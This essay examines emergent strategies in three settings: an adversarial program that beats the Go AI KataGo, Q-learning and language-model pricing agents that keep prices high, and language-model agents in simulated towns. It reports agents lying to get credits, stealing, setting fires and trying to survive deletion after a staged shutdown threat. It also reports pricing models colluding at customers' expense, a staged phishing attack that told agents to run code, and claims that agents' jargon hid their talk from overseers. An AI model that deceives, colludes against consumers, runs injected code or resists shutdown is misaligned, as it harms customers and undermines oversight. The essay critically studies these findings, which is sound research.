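By 2022, the Go program KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor, mostly by playing itself. It was far stronger than any human and seemed to have little left to learn about ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo.

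The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could use KataGo's network to predict replies to its moves. It started by playing randomly and faced successively stronger versions of KataGo.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early and then passing as well, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules used, KataGo got no points for a large area because a few of the adversary's stones remained there, although human players would have treated those stones as captured. This is the nearest thing in Go to box surfing. The adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

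A second adversary won in a way that didn't depend on passing. A player in Go captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often dropped only one move before the capture.

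KataGo looks ahead before each move, and its strength depends on the number of steps in that search, called *visits*. At 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

The adversary was a poor Go player, and amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the encirclement strategy from its games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

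The result is a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. All the players in this cycle are trying to win, whereas the cycles that Czarnecki and colleagues found in Go relied on players losing on purpose.

As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had used the encirclement against KataGo before, despite years of play by enthusiasts and professionals. It would not have worked against people, who can see that the ring is in danger. A strategy may therefore be missing from records of human play because it fails against humans, and become useful only when a different kind of opponent appears.

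### Attempts to defend against it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of games started from positions where the encirclement was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a variation of the same strategy.

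*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' continuing use of example positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to resist. The third used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional neural network. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge.

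| Program under attack | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | Encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more examples | Encirclement with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Encirclement by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
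| KataGo after nine rounds | Encirclement by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a vision transformer | Encirclement | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But each defended program still lost most of its games to at least one new attack at the search levels shown, and people could carry out several of these attacks themselves.

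The nine rounds were a deliberate autocurriculum, yet every adversary in them used some form of encirclement. Only the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it changed. To a person, these variations were only slightly different and no harder to counter, but KataGo had to learn each one almost as if it were a new strategy. Whether the process kept producing novelty therefore depends on whether novelty is judged by how different the variations look to a person or by how much KataGo had to learn.

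The gift attack used a different strategy, in which the adversary got KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit. KataGo couldn't recapture because of the rule against repeating an earlier board. Tseng and colleagues found this strategy by starting from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned the encirclement, so that it would explore more widely.

The failure of the vision transformer suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, although they don't rule out a more general problem with neural networks. If both players wrongly evaluate a ring of stones as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so neither loses a game because of the mistake. Self-play can then converge with a simple winning strategy still untried. An opponent found that strategy after training on different games with the sole objective of beating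 KataGo.

### Was everything already in the rules?

The rules of Go determine every legal game in advance, and the number of possible positions, about $10^{172}$, is finite. One could therefore object that neither AlphaGo nor KataGo's adversary created anything, since each only selected a possibility that already existed.

This is true in that no player can make a move the rules don't allow, but it applies just as much to people. The rules also allowed Lee's move 78 and every opening that chess masters have invented. Mathematical theorems likewise follow from their axioms, and we still count proving one as a discovery. The objection would rule out discovery by anyone, so we can't learn much from it about programs in particular.

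The rules of a game can imply a possibility without any player knowing about it. They state which moves are legal, but working out which are good takes far more calculation than anyone can do. KataGo had the rules of capture built in, and those rules implied that its ring of stones was in danger. It still rated its position as almost certainly winning, and the encirclement worked.

McGrath and colleagues use a mathematical version of this distinction for another purpose. A fixed calculation can't add information about a chess position, but it can make the information already there accessible to an observer with limited computing power. They found, for example, that a simple formula could identify many human chess concepts much more accurately from the later stages of AlphaZero's network than from the raw board.

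The rules also don't determine which possibilities a program will find. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the value of move 37 through self-play, and that chance events in training could have kept it from ever exploring such moves. Chance can also affect which chess openings AlphaZero prefers. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and looked at its replies to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, while the other two strongly preferred a different reply that grandmasters consider equally good.

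Go is a finite game, so even ordinary players would eventually run out of new strategies, as they soon do in tic-tac-toe. No move would be a discovery to someone who could calculate perfect play. Yet until 2022, the strongest Go programs had missed a strategy simple enough for a person to copy.

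## Choosing a price: learning algorithms that keep prices high

Unlike two Go players, two competing sellers can both gain, because high prices benefit them both at their customers' expense. Each could usually earn even more for a while by undercutting the other, which is why competition tends to bring prices down. When rivals keep prices high without an agreement, economists call it *tacit collusion*. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover pricing software that learns to collude by itself.

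*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning algorithms would keep prices high. In every round, two simulated sellers each chose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each unit cost 1 to supply, and the cheaper seller sold more, though some customers still preferred the other product. The sellers couldn't communicate, knew nothing about the market in advance and weren't told to collude.

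If each seller picks the best price for a single round given what the other charges, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that controlled both products would charge about 1.93. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) puts each seller's profit per round at 0.223 in the competitive case and 0.338 under monopoly, which is 51 per cent more.

Each seller remembered only the two prices from the last round. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and $15^{225}$ possible policies, a number with 265 digits.

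### Q-learning

A seller that uses *Q-learning* keeps a table with one entry for each price in each situation. The entry estimates how much profit the seller will make from then on if it charges that price, with later profits counting for less. After every round, the seller corrects the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\big].$$

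Here $s$ is the situation, $p$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit received and $s'$ the new situation. The correction moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the profit just received plus the highest estimate in the new situation. In the main experiment $\alpha$ was 0.15. The factor $\delta$, here 0.95, makes each round's profit count 5 per cent less than the previous round's.

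A seller normally charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks a price at random to find out what happens. The share of random choices fell from about 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds to 2 per cent after a million.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds, which typically took between 400,000 and several million rounds. They then measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers achieved, where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent the monopoly profit. The average was between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning settings. In the main experiment it was 85 per cent, a profit of about 0.320 a round, or 44 per cent more than under competition. The average fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per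 cent with four.

### The forced-deviation test

High prices alone don't show that sellers are colluding in the sense economists usually mean, because the sellers may not have discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore let each pair of sellers settle on prices, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. After that, both sellers followed their learned policies again.

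The other seller retaliated. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price to about 1.54. The two then gradually raised their prices, and in most cases they had returned to their original prices after five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the seller that had been forced to cut its price lost more in the price war than it gained from the cut. Its total profit, with later rounds discounted, typically fell by 3 or 4 per cent.

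Calvano and colleagues also tested sellers with no memory, which can't punish a price cut because they can't react to it. These sellers priced almost competitively. Sellers that gave less weight to future profits, and so had less reason to avoid punishment, also colluded less. When $\delta$ was 0.35, they achieved only 16 per cent of the possible gain, and up to 12 per cent could come from the price grid not including the exact competitive price.

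The retaliation had been foreseen, although no one programmed it. Economists had explained decades earlier how the threat of a price war can keep prices high, just as the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Calvano and colleagues compare the algorithms' behaviour to the "stick-and-carrot" strategies that Dilip Abreu described in 1986, in which sellers fight a short, harsh price war and then cooperate again. The algorithms' price wars were milder and ended more gradually. Legal scholars had also warned for several years that pricing software might learn to collude, and the experiment was designed to test this.

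Den Boer and colleagues go further and call such strategies "pre-programmed, as it were". The researchers who designed the sellers chose what they could remember, which prices they could charge and how their experimentation would decline, and these choices guarantee that collusive strategies exist. But as in Go, a learner still has to find such a strategy, so if the algorithms found one, the result is partly due to learning.

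### A strategy, or a failure to compete?

Researchers dispute whether they found one. Den Boer and colleagues examined a version with only two prices, the low competitive price and the high monopoly price. Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 16 policies per seller, few enough to check every pair.

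In 41 per cent of 1,000 simulations, both sellers learned Lindgren's rule 1001, which here means charging the high price only if both charged the same price in the last round. In another 2.4 per cent they learned *grim trigger*, which punishes a single price cut forever, and in 3.6 per cent they always charged the low price. In the remaining 53 per cent or so, at least one seller could have done better with a different policy. Both sellers still charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, which means much of the high pricing didn't come from punishment that made undercutting unprofitable.

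Den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of policies that passes the forced-deviation test without being collusive.

| Own last price | Rival's last price | First seller charges | Second seller charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| High | Low | High | Low |
| Low | High | Low | High |
| Low | Low | High | High |

Suppose both sellers are charging the high price and a researcher forces the first to cut its price. In the next round both charge the low price, and in the round after that both return to the high one. The first seller loses money, as it would under successful punishment, but the second charges the high price only because it hasn't learned a more profitable strategy. If it charged the low price in every round, the first seller would keep charging the high one, and the second would earn 0.368 a round instead of 0.338.

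In this example, forcing the second seller to cut its price would have exposed the problem. But with 15 prices, a seller can depart from its usual behaviour in so many ways, over so many rounds, that testing a few forced cuts can't rule out a profitable departure.

Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated battery operation and argued that seemingly collusive behaviour could come from too little exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms. A seller that stops experimenting too early may never learn how much it would earn at a lower price.

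Banchio and Mantegazza propose that the sellers' mistakes become linked. If both tend to change their prices at about the same time, each mostly charges a high price when its rival's is high and a low price when its rival's is low. Each then overestimates how profitable the high price is. Threats play no part in this, because their sellers have no memory of past prices and so can't punish each other.

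### Tests that separate the two explanations

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, then switched learning off and ran several tests on them. They measured collusion by price, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The trained pairs averaged 0.67.

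| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for a round | The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Force one seller to raise its price for a round | The other seller cut its price in 94% of pairs |
| Put a seller with a partner from another pair | Collusion fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
| Put a seller with a partner that cooperates until undercut, then punishes forever | 77% of sellers undercut it within four rounds |
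| Calculate the best possible reply to a seller's partner | It earned 17.5% more than the learned policy on average |

The first result confirms the pattern that Calvano and colleagues found. The second, which Epivent and Lambin had reported earlier, is odd, because a seller that raises its price leaves more customers for its rival. The algorithms could still be following a punishment strategy, since a rule could punish any departure from the usual prices. But Epivent and Lambin point out that nobody has documented people colluding in this way. If this is a strategy, the case for calling it new is stronger than it is for retaliation against price cuts.

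Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have a simpler explanation. In 89 per cent of their pairs, the sellers ended up at the same prices, or in the same repeating cycle, whichever of the 225 possible situations they started from. Such a pair will return to its usual prices after any disturbance, even one that gives neither seller a reason to punish the other. Calvano and colleagues had found the same property in 92 per cent of their sessions, but took it as evidence that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation.

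They also argued that the return was not purely mechanical, because after a small forced cut both sellers cut their prices further before raising them. That counts against a smooth drift back, but a mechanical return need not be smooth, since each policy is a table of 225 separate entries, many of which the sellers had rarely used. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers, pairs still returned to their original prices 70 per cent of the time, taking 14 rounds on average instead of 5, so training made the return faster and more reliable.

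Changing partners is a better test of whether a seller has learned a general rule. Collusion collapsed just as far when the newly matched sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, which suggests that the collapse wasn't caused by each seller punishing the other for charging a different price. Calvano and colleagues had also tried new partners, with learning left on, and described the coordination as "almost completely pair-specific". The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

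Eschenbaum and colleagues, whose work Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise, found that collusion continued after sellers changed partners if the sellers remembered only their own last price. Such a seller can't see a rival's price cut, so it can't respond to one. High prices that carry over to new partners therefore don't show that sellers have learned to punish price cuts.

The best-reply test is the most direct, because punishment sustains high prices only if no other policy is more profitable. Each seller's policy was a best reply to the other's in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Calvano and colleagues had reported that both sellers played best replies in about half of their sessions, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier calculation considered only one departure at a time, after which the seller returned to its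 learned policy. A best reply can involve repeated departures that take account of the rival's reactions.

They had also trained their sellers for a fixed two million rounds, with regular restarts, instead of waiting for them to stabilise. When they followed the original procedure, the gain from the best reply was 10.4 per cent, but they tried this with only five pairs.

The tests suggest that prices stay high partly because Q-learning sellers learn a response that makes a single price cut unprofitable, and partly because they stop experimenting before they find the more profitable plans available to them. Once a seller stops experimenting, it repeats one price or a short cycle of prices, so it produces no new behaviour.

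### More prices and faster learners

In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021), two sellers took turns setting prices. With a small set of prices to choose from, they learned collusive equilibria, in which neither seller could gain by changing its policy. As the set grew, they more often ended up in price cycles instead, though prices still stayed above the competitive level.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, increasing the number of available prices from 15 to 100 reduced the profit gain to 70 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a much steeper fall with training fixed at two million rounds. Their price measure fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200, when almost every pair of sellers charged the same price, about 1.58. This is close to the best price against a rival that chooses at random. The sellers had many more table entries to fill, so they may hardly have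 begun to learn about each other.

Den Boer and colleagues criticise the grid because most of its prices are above the competitive one. Two sellers that choose from it at random charge 1.70 on average and earn more than they would by competing. Collusion also takes too long to develop. It needs hundreds of thousands of rounds, but with $\delta$ at 0.95, everything after the first 165 contributes less than 0.1 per cent of the total that the sellers are supposed to maximise. In the published version of *Artificial Collusion*, they add that the sellers have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, and that such synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

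Newer algorithms learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern method that can set any price in a range instead of choosing from a fixed set. The sellers could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36 per cent of simulations, they had learned punishments that made a one-round departure from those prices unprofitable. In the rest, a seller could typically gain only a few hundredths of a per cent by departing, so it had little incentive to do so.

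Both explanations may be right for different runs. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that Q-learning firms can keep prices high through three kinds of policy. Two involve reward and punishment, and the third, "naive collusion", does not. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) tested whether people would let software set their prices. The experiment used a Q-learning algorithm that had learned in self-play to cooperate with a cooperative rival and punish a deviation for exactly one round.

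### Language models as sellers

Q-learning sellers need a long and costly training period, so a real business is unlikely to use them. A language model can start setting prices immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in the same kind of market. After each round, each model saw every seller's price and the demand for its own product. Its instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximise long-term profit. They didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was also a computer program. The models could influence each other only through their prices.

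Two models quickly reached prices and profits well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions that differed in only a few lines. One repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that lowering the price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a newer and much more capable model.

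The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a price, which allowed a test that isn't possible with a Q-learning table. Models with the first set of instructions wrote more about avoiding price wars. To find out whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session, and let the simulation continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. When the passage was about undercutting, it set lower prices.

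This is good evidence that concern about price wars helped keep prices high. The models also tended to respond to a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several rounds, less strongly each time, which supports the same conclusion. The evidence that they learned a strategy in the market is much weaker, because the concern may come from their training. Fish and colleagues leave open what in that training makes the models avoid price wars.

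Language models can also collude by dividing a market between them, as human cartels have long done. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which model-run firms chose how much of several goods to produce and, without communicating directly, came to specialise in different ones. It also cites 2026 work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned a newer strategy, exploiting the biases of AI shopping assistants.

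### Evidence from real markets

Pricing software is common. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, in which over a third of the sellers had automated their prices. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the businesses that have begun to use generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster than other firms.

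Larger markups don't prove collusion. Better software can also raise a firm's profits by predicting demand more accurately, and firms whose markups are already growing may be more likely to buy it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite studies of German petrol stations and online retail that found measurable effects on competition, but they warn that market data show only the prices sellers charge. The data don't show what would have happened after a price cut that nobody made, which the forced-deviation test examines. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand the software and test it in a simulation of the industry.

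## A fixed list of tools: language-model agents in simulated towns and on a social network

A language model can act as an agent if software gives it *tools*, which are named functions such as "go to a place" or "send a message". At each step, the model reads a description of its situation and picks a tool, and the software runs it. Developers write the list of tools, but a tool for sending messages accepts any text the model writes, so these agents are less restricted than the pricing algorithms that could only choose one of 15 prices.

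That makes the restriction much weaker. A 50-word post drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take $10{,}000^{50} = 10^{200}$ forms, more than the number of positions in Go. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and a message does little in a simulated town until another agent reads it and reacts. Still, an agent with a single messaging tool can bargain, threaten or lie without a separate tool for each.

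Language-model agents also start with what they learned from their training text, which describes elections, thefts and cults and includes plenty of fiction about rogue machines. OpenAI's hide-and-seek players, by contrast, began by moving at random, so they had to learn to build shelters by playing the game. If a group of language-model agents founds a religion, they may be imitating what they have read, or a person may have asked for it, either in the instructions every agent receives or in a private request to one of them. Anyone who attributes the religion to the agents' interaction has to address both explanations, and two widely reported experiments from 2026 show how difficult that is.

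### Emergence World

In 2023, researchers at Stanford placed 25 language-model characters in a simulated town called Smallville, where they behaved in socially believable ways. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a longer experiment of this kind. They made five copies of a town with more than 40 locations, put ten agents in each and ran them for 15 days. In four of the towns, all ten agents used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, the agents used a mixture of the four models. The roles, rules, starting money and tools were the same in all five towns.

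The agents had more than 120 tools for things like walking, talking, keeping a diary, writing blog posts and running code. Some tools worked only in certain places. For example, an agent had to go to the town hall to vote. Agents lost energy over time and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. At regular intervals, the agents pitched their recent achievements to one another and voted on who deserved more credits. They could also pass proposals with 70 per cent of the vote, including ones to amend the town's constitution or delete an agent.

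The agents could even vote to add a tool, if one of them wrote the code and a separate reviewing agent approved it. The action space was therefore not strictly fixed, but it hardly grew. Across all five towns, the agents added two tools and used them nine times in total.

The table shows how the towns turned out. The crime counts come from *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, which built the platform. The other figures come from the paper.

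| Model | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |

All the Grok agents were dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they did little else. They didn't do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week. Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as a largely stable democracy with zero crime, but its agents voted for proposals 98 per cent of the time, which Akkil and colleagues call rubber-stamping.

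The paper's exact numbers may be unreliable, because some of them conflict. For the mixed town, its breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations instead of 352. The breakdown lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora, but a later passage gives 56.

### What the designers supplied

A "crime" in these counts is a successful use of one of three tools, which let an agent punch someone, steal credits or set fire to a building. The designers had to think of arson to write an arson tool, so an agent that uses it has not found an unforeseen strategy. Akkil and colleagues say they included these tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas". They could not know in advance how often each model would use them.

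The paper states that the rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the prompts it reproduces are less clear. None of the constitution's five original articles bans theft, violence or arson. Every agent's instructions called physical violence "criminal" and described theft as illegal, risky and "not recommended". Only the description of the arson tool dealt with arson. It called arson an extreme criminal act and told agents to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which an agent could easily read as guidance on how to play its character.

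The instructions also gave agents a reason to be violent. Each agent had a need called Influence, which it could restore by getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts or asserting "social dominance". The listed examples of social dominance included punching and intimidation. The sentence about violence being criminal came next. Elsewhere in the instructions, agents were told to have a bias toward action and warned that passive observation would reduce their energy and influence.

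Some of the roles pushed in the same direction. Anchor was called a "conflict mediator", but its instructions began "You manufacture productive conflict". They described complacency as the enemy and recommended "physical confrontations" as one way to create real stakes. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was supposed to gather secrets, use them as leverage and "take what you can". Flora, the resource strategist, was supposed to use her resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals.

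The agents' behaviour reflected these instructions. Within hours of the start of the Grok run, Blackbox punched Anchor. Anchor hit back with the words "punch the complacency out!", which closely follow its role description. About an hour later, Flora accused Anchor of being a tax evader and stole its credits. Flora's role had a more peaceful result in the Claude town. She had been instructed that the economy should punish inaction, and on the first day she proposed an inaction tax, which passed.

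The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude agents received the same ones and never punched anybody. The choice of model clearly made a difference, but it is harder to say how large or reliable that difference is. Akkil and colleagues ran each version "several times", without saying how many, and report one representative run of each. They say the broad outcome for each town was the same every time but the figures varied, and they warn against using the results to rank models. They also used cheaper models instead of the companies' best ones to keep costs down.

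### Did the agents corrupt one another?

Emergence AI concluded that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but one of them stole in the mixed town.

The evidence is one agent's behaviour on one day. Flora, a Gemini agent in the mixed town, had burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and set fire to the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade intimidated her once and stole from her twice. These three violations were the only ones by either of the town's two Claude agents in 8,168 actions. The main crime count excludes the intimidation.

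Kade may not have learned any new norm. Nobody in the Claude town had burned down Kade's home, so it had never faced the same provocation. Retaliating against the agent that harmed you and leaving everyone else alone is close to tit for tat, which a language model would have picked up from its training text. Kade's role also included an instruction to take risks that other agents avoid.

The Grok agents changed much more, and for the better. Violations made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But the violence in the Grok town came in chains of retaliation, so violations may instead have been rarer in the mixed town because it had only three Grok agents to keep such a chain going. Each town has only one reported run, so neither explanation has much support.

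Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off when, according to Emergence AI's post, seven of the ten agents had died. The paper suggests that the agents had either exhausted the behaviour or begun to restrain themselves, but the deaths would be a simpler explanation.

### Things the agents did without a special tool

The designers supplied no tool for lying, but agents could lie in any message, so deception is a better place to look for behaviour that the designers didn't build in. The most common lie was claiming to have no credits while begging for some, when the town's records showed that the agent had credits.

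Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 recorded actions and flag possible deception. They then checked the flags against the records. In the mixed town, the records supported only 12 of 28 flags. The model had flagged true accusations of theft and arson as fabricated. In the Claude town, the records supported 18 flags, and another 11 came from experiments in which agents openly planned to spread a false claim and see who believed it. These 29 flags came from about six episodes, because an agent that sent one lie to five others received five flags.

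The same check weakened reports of corruption, because the agents talked about it far more than they carried it out. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records for all five towns contain only two completed trades. No bribe was both paid and acted on.

The designers did not program the lies, but the lies were foreseeable. The designers listed deception among the things they had prohibited, although the prompts they printed contain no such ban, and begging under false pretences is a very old trick. The town with no recorded crimes had the most confirmed lies, so the crime count, which was based on three tools, was a poor guide to how honestly its agents behaved.

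Akkil and colleagues are more impressed by Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town. On the twelfth day, it published a statistical analysis of 2,110 tool calls, cited four earlier papers by agents in the town, and made four predictions with probabilities so that others could score them later. It also used a tool for placing coloured bricks to build a monument to the agents who had died.

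This took planning over many days and several tools, so it meets the standard for a complex strategy. But the designers had asked for most of the behaviour involved. They told every agent that scientific exploration was the richest calling in the town, and rewarded good blog posts with Influence. Lovely's role was to preserve the community's history and create traditions. Nobody told it to build a monument, but a monument is an unsurprising result of giving a community historian a supply of bricks.

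Emergence AI's post gives two more examples, both about Mira, a Gemini agent. Mira tested whether its billboard posts could influence the humans running the simulation. The company presents this as an awareness that it had not explicitly programmed. But Mira's role was to run social experiments, spread strategic information and build a model good enough to engineer other agents' behaviour. Applying these instructions to people as well as agents is a smaller step than the company's description implies.

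Later, after its relationships and the town's government had broken down, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own deletion. In its diary it called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The designers had provided the voting procedure and the penalty, though they may well not have expected an agent to use them on itself. We can learn less from the diary entry than from the vote, because characters in novels explain their suicides in much the same language, and a model can write such a sentence without the state of mind a person would have when writing it.

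The mixed town's survivors proposed creating a new agent called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing. They passed a welcome protocol, published a letter to the newcomer, and built an audit named after Lux, which was one of only two new tools in the study. Agents that act mainly through text can cooperate for days on something that exists only in what they have written, whereas hide-and-seek players can only use objects that are present in their environment.

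### How long the novelty lasted

The experiment did not measure whether new kinds of behaviour kept appearing, but several of its results suggest an early plateau. The type of outcome in each town was largely settled by the end of the first week. Akkil and colleagues welcome this because it might let operators predict where a group of agents is heading, but it counts against open-endedness. The Claude agents had a routine for passing laws by the second day and kept it up for the rest of the run. Flora's arson campaign grew from three buildings on the fourth day to twelve on the twelfth, but she was still doing the same thing.

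The agents also left part of their action space unused. In the three towns that lasted, at least three agents used between 73 and 82 per cent of the standard tools, not counting the criminal ones. The percentages were similar even though the towns had very different politics.

The content of the messages did keep changing because the agents received real news and weather from New York every day, but a change of topic doesn't count as a new strategy.

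### The second edition

Emergence AI ran the experiment again from 29 June 2026 and announced the results in September. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (2026) reports that the new version had eight towns and lasted 16 days. Seven towns each used a single newer model (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5), and the eighth used a mix of them. The Grok agents again died out on the fourth day.

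The designers again supplied the crimes. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), theft was now a setting on the tool for transferring money, and there was still a tool for arson. The researchers also staged three attacks:

- On the fourth day, they sent messages that promised free credits to agents who ran some code. One message claimed to come from another resident.
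- On the tenth, a fake circular from the town hall announced that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI projects, including the town and everyone in it.
- On the thirteenth, they introduced a search tool that let agents read one another's private diaries, and said openly that it came from a hack.

Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents that believed humans might shut down the experiment looked for ways to survive deletion. This is a poor test of what agents would come up with by themselves, because the researchers wrote the threat and stories about machines resisting shutdown are among the most familiar in science fiction. The phishing test is more clearly relevant in practice, because if an agent runs malicious code, it doesn't matter to the victim whether the behaviour is original.

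The most widely reported result was that agents had invented a language. They repeated certain phrases until they took on a local meaning. In the GPT town, "clean null" came to mean that someone had checked for a signal and confirmed it was absent, and agents used the phrase 863 times. In the mixed town, a "cold read" was an independent check to settle a dispute. One agent's warning that the "ledger remembers who" spread among the agents and appeared almost 5,000 times. According to La Nación, researchers couldn't understand nearly 55 per cent of messages in the Gemini town, about 50 per cent in the GPT town and over 40 per cent in the Claude town. In the Qwen and Mistral towns, the share almost always stayed below 5 per cent.

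The examples in these reports are English phrases with specialised meanings, like those any profession or group of friends develops, so "language" is too strong a word for them. The agents' style also changed. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Нова притеснителна симулация* that the GPT agents shortened their messages and dropped the grammar, while the Gemini agents became long-winded and used a lot of jargon.

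Nobody told the agents to develop this jargon, and Emergence AI's chief executive, Satya Nitta, says the company doesn't know why it happened. The design of the first edition suggests a possible reason. At every turn, each agent's prompt included its memories and summaries of past conversations. Language models tend to continue in the style of what they have just read, so a phrase that enters these records is more likely to come up again, and other agents then add it to their own records. If the second edition used a similar design, a few chance phrases could have spread through a town without any agent intending to create a code.

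Nitta also says there is clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. Messages that humans can't follow are not, by themselves, evidence of this. Two surgeons may talk in abbreviations without hiding anything from the patient. To show concealment, the researchers would need to find, for example, that agents used more jargon when they discussed something forbidden or believed that people were reading.

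Emergence AI has a commercial interest in these results. Barkley describes it as a startup that helps small businesses build applications with AI, and Qubit says it mainly develops and studies AI agents. The company ends its May post by arguing that future autonomous systems will need formally verified safety architectures, or software limits mathematically proven to hold. It has published the first edition's prompts and logs, and much of the criticism above relies on them. Their release makes that study easier to check than most.

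### Moltbook

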